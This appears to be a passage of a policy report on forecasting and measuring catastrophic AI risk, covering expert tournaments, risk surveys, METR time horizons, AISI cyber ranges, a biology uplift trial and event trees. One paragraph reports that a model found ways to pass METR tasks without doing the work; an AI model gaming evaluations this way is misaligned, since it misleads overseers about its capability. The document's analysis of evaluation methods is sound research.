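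Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 30 percent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 10 or 50 percent can expect 0.25 (lower is better). A score means little by itself, so organisers have to compare forecasters with one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

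### Why a forecast of 0.3 percent can hardly be checked

Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. After a year without an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both scores look excellent, but the difference between the two forecasts could decide a policy. In the outbreak example, the version of the rule that removed only a tenth of the risk broke even at a risk of 1 percent, so it is worth adopting only if the second expert is right.

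If the true risk of an epidemic is 1.5 percent a year, the chance of *n* years without one is 0.985 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 percent after 199 years. Two centuries without an epidemic would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the 1.5 percent figure. But even if the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one epidemic in that time, which would leave it unclear which figure is right.

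An observer would need about 600 years to pick the right figure 19 times out of 20, whichever was true. The lower figure implies about two epidemics in that period and the higher one about nine, so the observer would choose the higher figure after counting five or more. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout.

A tournament can ask many questions instead of tracking forecasts for many years, but it would need about 600 independent questions on events of similar rarity. Someone who did well on questions about dam failures and royal abdications might still know nothing about viruses. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that are informative about the long run.

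### The 2022 tournament and its results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered questions about the near and distant future, and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another.

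In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind but reject its estimates.

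Experts and superforecasters disagreed more as the events became more extreme. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biology experts put the probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.8 percent. For extinction from the same cause, the estimates were 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

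| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by a factor of 60 and the superforecasters by a factor of 32. In these cases, experts expected more of their own technology than outsiders did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

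Neither group's typical member beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but did not beat the trend formula. For near-term questions about AI capabilities, a ministry should therefore plot the trend before it pays for a panel, and ask the panel mainly why the trend might not continue.

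The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so a government can't settle the dispute over extinction by asking the people who did best on the first 38 questions. More results will help only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in which people who were worried about AI worked with people who weren't to find questions that would bring their views closer together. The typical pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. One of the best questions they found is likely to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points when its answer is known in 2030.

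### Biological risk, with and without safeguards

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated what that chance would be given 13 hypothetical advances in AI and given several safeguards.

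The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

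The experts misjudged by at least five years when a model would gain the capability that they thought would multiply the risk by five. They had assumed that such a model was still years away, so it doesn't follow from their estimates that the risk is now 1.5 percent. When the model arrived early, they could have decided that the danger was greater than they had thought, or that the test was easier than they had thought.

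A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again found a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, which suggests that opinion did not simply jump to the higher figure. This survey, also the source of the quartiles in the outbreak example, had different participants and a slightly broader definition, since $1 trillion in damage also counted. The participants who best predicted the result of a laboratory trial held much the same views on the outbreak risk as the rest.

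The 2025 study also gives a rare estimate of how much safeguards might reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. Even with that capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept the weights of their leading models private and prevented users from bypassing the filters, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

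### Why two surveys from 2026 seem to clash

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth round of questions to its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from May and June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. They estimated this for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

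| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), sounds far more alarming. This study by MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Assuming that organisations and governments took no new precautions, they gave an average probability of a catastrophe within five years of 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks.

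Both surveys cover the period to 2030, yet the highest LEAP figure for that date is 1 percent. Most of the difference comes from how the surveys define "catastrophe". LEAP's threshold is a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, whereas Saeri and colleagues' is one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of "mass harm that could kill millions", but a $100 billion loss would meet the definition even if nobody died.

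A loss of $100 billion over five years is also close to the current rate of cybercrime losses, since Americans reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's median forecasts imply a total of roughly $170 billion for 2026 to 2030 if AI progress is slow, although only part of that crime would involve AI. An expert who added up the losses from many small frauds could therefore reach the "catastrophic" level, while one who pictured a single attack would not.

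LEAP asked a second question closer to the MIT one. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15 percent by 2031, much closer to MIT's 21 percent. Some disagreement remains, because LEAP's probability is lower even though its threshold of 50 deaths is far below MIT's threshold of a million.

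Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers pooled the answers. LEAP reports medians, while the MIT study reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards. The MIT participants also rated only their own fields, and some had volunteered for the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both features may have raised the estimates, and they describe the results as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. They nevertheless argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Applying that standard makes sense only if the estimate is roughly right.

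The 24 probabilities can't be combined either, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps design a biological weapon belongs in two of them). Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating the chance of at least one catastrophe as if the risks were independent. For 18 risks with a 10 percent chance each, that calculation would give 85 percent.

The two surveys are compatible as guides to planning. A government could reasonably plan for an AI-related loss of $100 billion this decade while regarding the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 as very unlikely. It would be wrong to use the MIT figure to justify powers meant for the larger disaster.

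LEAP's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, but the order did not count because the company had already released them. Precise questions make forecasts easy to score, but they can exclude events that readers care about.

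### Comparing rules with conditional forecasts

To decide whether to adopt a rule, a regulator needs the same people to estimate the risk with and without it, rather than a single probability of catastrophe. In the biological study, the safeguards were estimated to cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, in a world where AI had the ability in question. If the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, as in the outbreak example, the safeguards would prevent an average loss of $8.5 billion a year in that world. If an official thought there was only a 10 percent chance of AI having that ability, the expected benefit would be $850 million a year, plus whatever the safeguards would achieve if AI lacked it.

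Comparing an expert's risk estimates under two rules shows which rule that expert thinks is better, and people who disagree about the level of risk may still agree on that. The size of the difference remains uncertain, because an expert who doubles every probability also doubles the difference between any two of them.

However, the question has to specify the rule. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, which lowered the experts' estimate of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 percent. They deliberately kept the description short, and accept that the experts may have had different policies in mind. The result suggests that experts believe something useful can be done, but a legislator cannot attribute the nine-point drop to any particular law. In the biological study, the 0.4 percent estimate is for a package of measures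 and assumes that they are in place and work.

A conditional forecast can also be correct and still mislead about a rule's effect. Suppose a government adopts a strict rule only after a frightening incident, when the risk has risen to 2 percent, and the rule cuts it to 1 percent. If there is no incident, the government doesn't adopt the rule, and the risk is 0.2 percent. A good forecaster would put the risk at 1 percent if the government adopts the rule and 0.2 percent if it doesn't. The rule would then appear to multiply the risk by five, even though it halves it. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the government adopts the rule.

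Nobody can score both a forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a rule and a forecast of what will happen if it doesn't, because only one of those conditions will occur. The best check is to ask forecasters about earlier, intermediate results, such as how many DNA suppliers will screen their orders a year after a law takes effect.

The same caution applies to LEAP's two futures. The forecast chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The difference does not measure how much a law to slow AI would reduce the risk, because whatever makes progress slow in the first future may also make that future safer in other ways. Such a law would also have drawbacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's next round, the median expert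 expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid.

These forecasts are also difficult to combine into one overall figure. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate future. If the risk in the moderate future lies between the risks in the other two, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is between 0.3 and 0.7 percent. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the survey asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress had a 23 percent chance.

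### Whether such numbers should influence policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard probabilities of human extinction from AI. An insurer can predict car accidents because many similar drivers have had them, but nothing resembling the loss of control over a superintelligent machine has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. The outcome for AI, however, depends on future technology and how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable theory of either. They therefore consider these probabilities guesses that look precise because they are expressed as numbers.

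Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't make a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers reliable. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. She might overestimate the rarest dangers by a factor of thousands. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts on ordinary questions to show reliably, using the Brier score, that she is worse.

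The figure of a trillion questions partly depends on assuming that the two people answer different questions, so that chance differences between their questions hide the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 on events with a probability below 1 percent. That is still far more than any tournament on catastrophic risk has resolved, so the practical conclusion is the same.

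Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens, so guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy. In future rounds, participants might stay close to the last published median.

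Their main argument, however, is political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by forbidding the publication of model weights, owes them a reason they can examine, and the median estimate of an expert panel is not such a reason. This argument is persuasive for extinction but weaker for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths or a large cyberattack, because past epidemics, laboratory accidents and computer intrusions provide some relevant experience.

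A government that ignores probability estimates still has to judge the risk. A ministry that rejects the rule in the outbreak example is acting as if the risk were below 0.2 percent or the rule would not work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That principle is defensible for a liberal state, but it is a choice about who should bear the risk of error that statistics can't settle.

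People can check forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, within a few years. The record is mixed. Epoch AI scored 421 people, many of them early in their careers and expecting fast progress, on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was nearly exact for a benchmark of very hard mathematics (40 percent, against an actual 40.7) and for one of machine-learning research. But they expected a score of 62 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the best system reached 82. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

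Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated two of the capabilities that matter most for regulation. LEAP's experts may also have been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a year after that forecast, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. One early success does not refute a 60 percent forecast, but a plan that assumed AI would not reach this milestone until 2040 would already be out of date.

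RAND's review of the subject proposes a different use for forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, agree that the methods are immature and that definitions distort the results. In one large survey, AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. A year earlier, the corresponding dates had been 2060 and 2164. (Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

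Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to choose and organise scenarios, rather than prepare for a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and serious and demands preparation. By the same reasoning, a ministry should have a plan for human-level AI within a few years even if most of its advisers expect it later. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about particular policies, and governments to choose signposts, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate of 26 percent for August 2026 measures something slightly different, at one company, but it suggests that officials should decide soon how they would respond to that signpost.

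This approach answers much of the objection, because a plan for an emergency needs less justification than a restriction. It still requires some judgment of probability, since somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and a finance ministry can't fund all of them. Forecasts are probably most useful for ranking scenarios and deciding how early a trigger should be, but they are too weak to support a costly restriction by themselves.

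### AI systems as forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive, and AI systems now compete with them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better) on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of people and machines. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system gathers recent information, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to produce the final answer.

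Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human results date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams and when they have time to update their forecasts. Some AI systems may also copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The institute acknowledged that the human baseline is old and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

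Good Judgment also pointed to quarterly contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in which professional forecasters had led the AI systems by a large margin. That lead has nearly disappeared. In "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. AI systems have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 contest. AFP reported in "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (October 2026) that AI systems had since taken the top two places.

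For regulators, the main advantage of AI forecasting is volume. A ministry could have AI systems update hundreds of forecasts every week, including variants of the same question under different rules, and reserve human experts for questions where the forecasts change suddenly. It should probably not rely on a developer's model to forecast the dangers of that developer's products.

Good results on short-term questions do not show that a system or a person can judge a risk of 0.3 percent. Some researchers already use language models as simulated experts to estimate such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop, describes promising results in which the models' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known outcomes. Some participants were uneasy about the lack of validation. Catastrophic risks offer no outcomes to compare with, and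 human experts disagree about them, so a model that imitates the experts well may also reproduce their mistakes.

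## Capability measurements, controlled trials and risk models

A ministry that distrusts expert opinion can ask for measurements instead. Evaluators can test how AI models perform on set tasks, and controlled trials can measure how much a model helps its users. Neither method gives the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that, analysts have to model the steps between a capability and the harm, and they still need expert judgement where data are missing.

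### The METR time horizon

AI tests go out of date quickly, because the best models soon score close to 100 percent and the test no longer separates them. METR expresses a model's ability in human working time instead, which allows comparisons over many years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating and fit a curve to the results:

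*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's "50 percent time horizon". The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

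The curve can be very shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about one hour, which implies a *b* of roughly 0.56. On that curve, the model fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour, but still completes about a third of those that take a 40-hour week. The failures matter more to a company that wants dependable work, but a criminal who can tolerate failure would care more about the successes. Trying again doesn't always help, though. Of the tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

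The rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 is seven and a half doublings, but the 12-hour figure is rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time since March 2024 would be 3.6 months at the lower end of that interval and 2.3 months at the upper end. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the record would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

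Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend are solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, including the attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Nearly three of the doublings since March 2024 fell within that 2-to-30-minute range, so they are weak evidence of how fast models will move from tasks that take days to tasks that take weeks.

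### When models outgrow the tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found ways to pass tasks without doing the work. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. A law that referred to "the METR time horizon" would therefore have to specify how to score cheating, and that choice alone could put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below a threshold of one working week.

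METR published its latest results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models most effectively on problems that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics. The original time-horizon tasks are also computer-marked,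 so the time-horizon trend may overstate progress in the rest of a researcher's job.

### Cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses time horizons more narrowly, to track how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates horizons at 80 percent reliability. It also limits how much text a model may read and write on each task, because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The published figures therefore understate what the models can do.

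In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software tasks at the same reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin.

A planner can turn a doubling time into a date with a short formula:

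months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. A legislature might have wanted a duty to begin when a model could reliably complete attack tasks that take an expert eight hours, which is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. At 8 months per doubling, models would have reached that threshold after 39 months, around New Year 2029. Within three months, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which meant models would reach the threshold after 23 months, around September 2027, or 16 months earlier.

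Both dates were too late, since by May 2026 Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a very small sample, and a larger set might have included some that the model could not complete, but a law timed to the faster trend would still have come more than a year late. Errors in the horizon matter less in forecasts this long. If the starting figure were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date would shift by 1.2 doublings, which is less than six months at the faster rate.

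AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and no active defenders. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that the risk calculation has changed.

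A success rate that goes from zero to 100 percent between models released in the same year gives regulators no warning. Counting the steps each model completes, as AISI does for The Last Ones, could reveal progress earlier. Early warning matters because AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released only 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that smaller gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027 or soon after, and remove any safeguards it has.

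### The laboratory trial

A high score in biology is harder to interpret, because someone still has to do the work by hand. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and worked with a harmless virus. They had the equipment and materials but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included useless ones.

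The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' misuse filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Participants succeeded if they completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent).

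The trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate AI's effect on that outcome precisely. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about a third of the time.

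The AI group did slightly better on the intermediate results. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe this as a modest benefit.

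Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, attributes more of the failure to the models' advice and less to AI's inability to teach manual skill, which many people had assumed was the cause. The models often gave wrong advice on a step in the DNA task that needs only a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them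 (41 percent) succeeded. The original count was that 56 people had ordered the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, which made the bench work look like the obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future one. Studies without laboratory work already show larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, although no plan was fully workable.

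### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

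If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, as forecast, about 21 of the 77 people would have succeeded. Only four did, which clearly refutes that forecast. The evidence against the forecast of AI's relative benefit is weaker, because 27 percent is 2.25 times the forecast 12 percent without AI, and the trial's wide interval does not exclude that ratio. Forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work is and probably wrong about how much AI helps with it.

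Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, the point at which the full rule in the outbreak example breaks even. One trial with nine successes was therefore enough to remove the rule's whole margin at the median. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, and the median was 0.7 percent.

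The forecasters did not expect this soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a spread of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters probably agreed so closely because they had all seen the same result. If newer models have stopped giving the wrong advice, 7 percent could be much too low.

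### What this means for a trigger based on test scores

The same kinds of forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test years earlier than most experts had forecast, but the novices in the trial, who used o3 among other models, gained little from them.

A law restricting the release of any model with that score would have restricted o3 for an ability that novices could hardly use. Still, a test that models pass a year or two before they become useful in the lab is a reasonable early trigger for measures that are cheap or take a long time to set up, such as DNA screening. For a costly restriction, a legislature could reasonably demand evidence from people using the models in the lab.

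That evidence comes slowly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and two of the developers released new models during the trial. A regulator that always waited for trial results would be acting on evidence about the previous year's models. A quicker check would be to give each new model the questions the novices asked in 2025 and have biologists mark the answers. This would not measure manual skill, but it would show whether the model still makes the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and it might take days instead of months.

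Test scores are probably a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk, because an AI agent can carry out an intrusion by itself, on the same kind of computers it would encounter outside the test. But AISI cautions that its time horizons don't show how models would perform against real, defended systems.

### Event trees and pathway models

Even a perfect measurement of capability leaves out how many people would misuse the capability, what would stop them and how much damage they would do. Nuclear engineers have long used event trees for such questions. An event tree begins with something going wrong and splits at each point where a safeguard might hold or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. A pathway model similarly traces the steps from a hazard to the harm, with or without numbers, and may include the attackers' motives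 and resources.

The tree below covers attacks on electricity companies by criminals who use AI, and its figures are invented. The last two columns give the expected yearly loss when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Loss at low value | Loss at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 20 | 40 | $120 million | $480 million |
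| Chance of getting into the company's network | 15% | 30% | 60% | $120 million | $480 million |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | $60 million | $960 million |
| Chance that manual backups then fail | 10% | 20% | 40% | $120 million | $480 million |
| Damage from one blackout | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $24 million | $2.4 billion |

With the central values, the tree gives 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12 blackouts a year, or about one every eight years, and an expected loss of $240 million a year. Because the tree multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the expected loss. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the input with the widest range, which here is the damage from one blackout, a quantity unrelated to AI.

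If the five errors are independent, the top of the plausible range for the yearly loss is about 360 times the bottom. If AISI's tests revealed the exact chance of getting into a network, that ratio would fall only to about 305. If engineers instead worked out the exact cost of a blackout, it would fall to about 39. In this invented case, a ministry that wants a better risk estimate should pay for a study of blackouts before another AI evaluation.

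The errors may not be independent. A new AI model that makes networks easier to break into will probably make the control systems easier to reach too, and may attract more attackers. The expected loss would be $77 billion a year with every input at its high value and less than $1 million a year with every input at its low value.

### Published models of AI-assisted cyberattack

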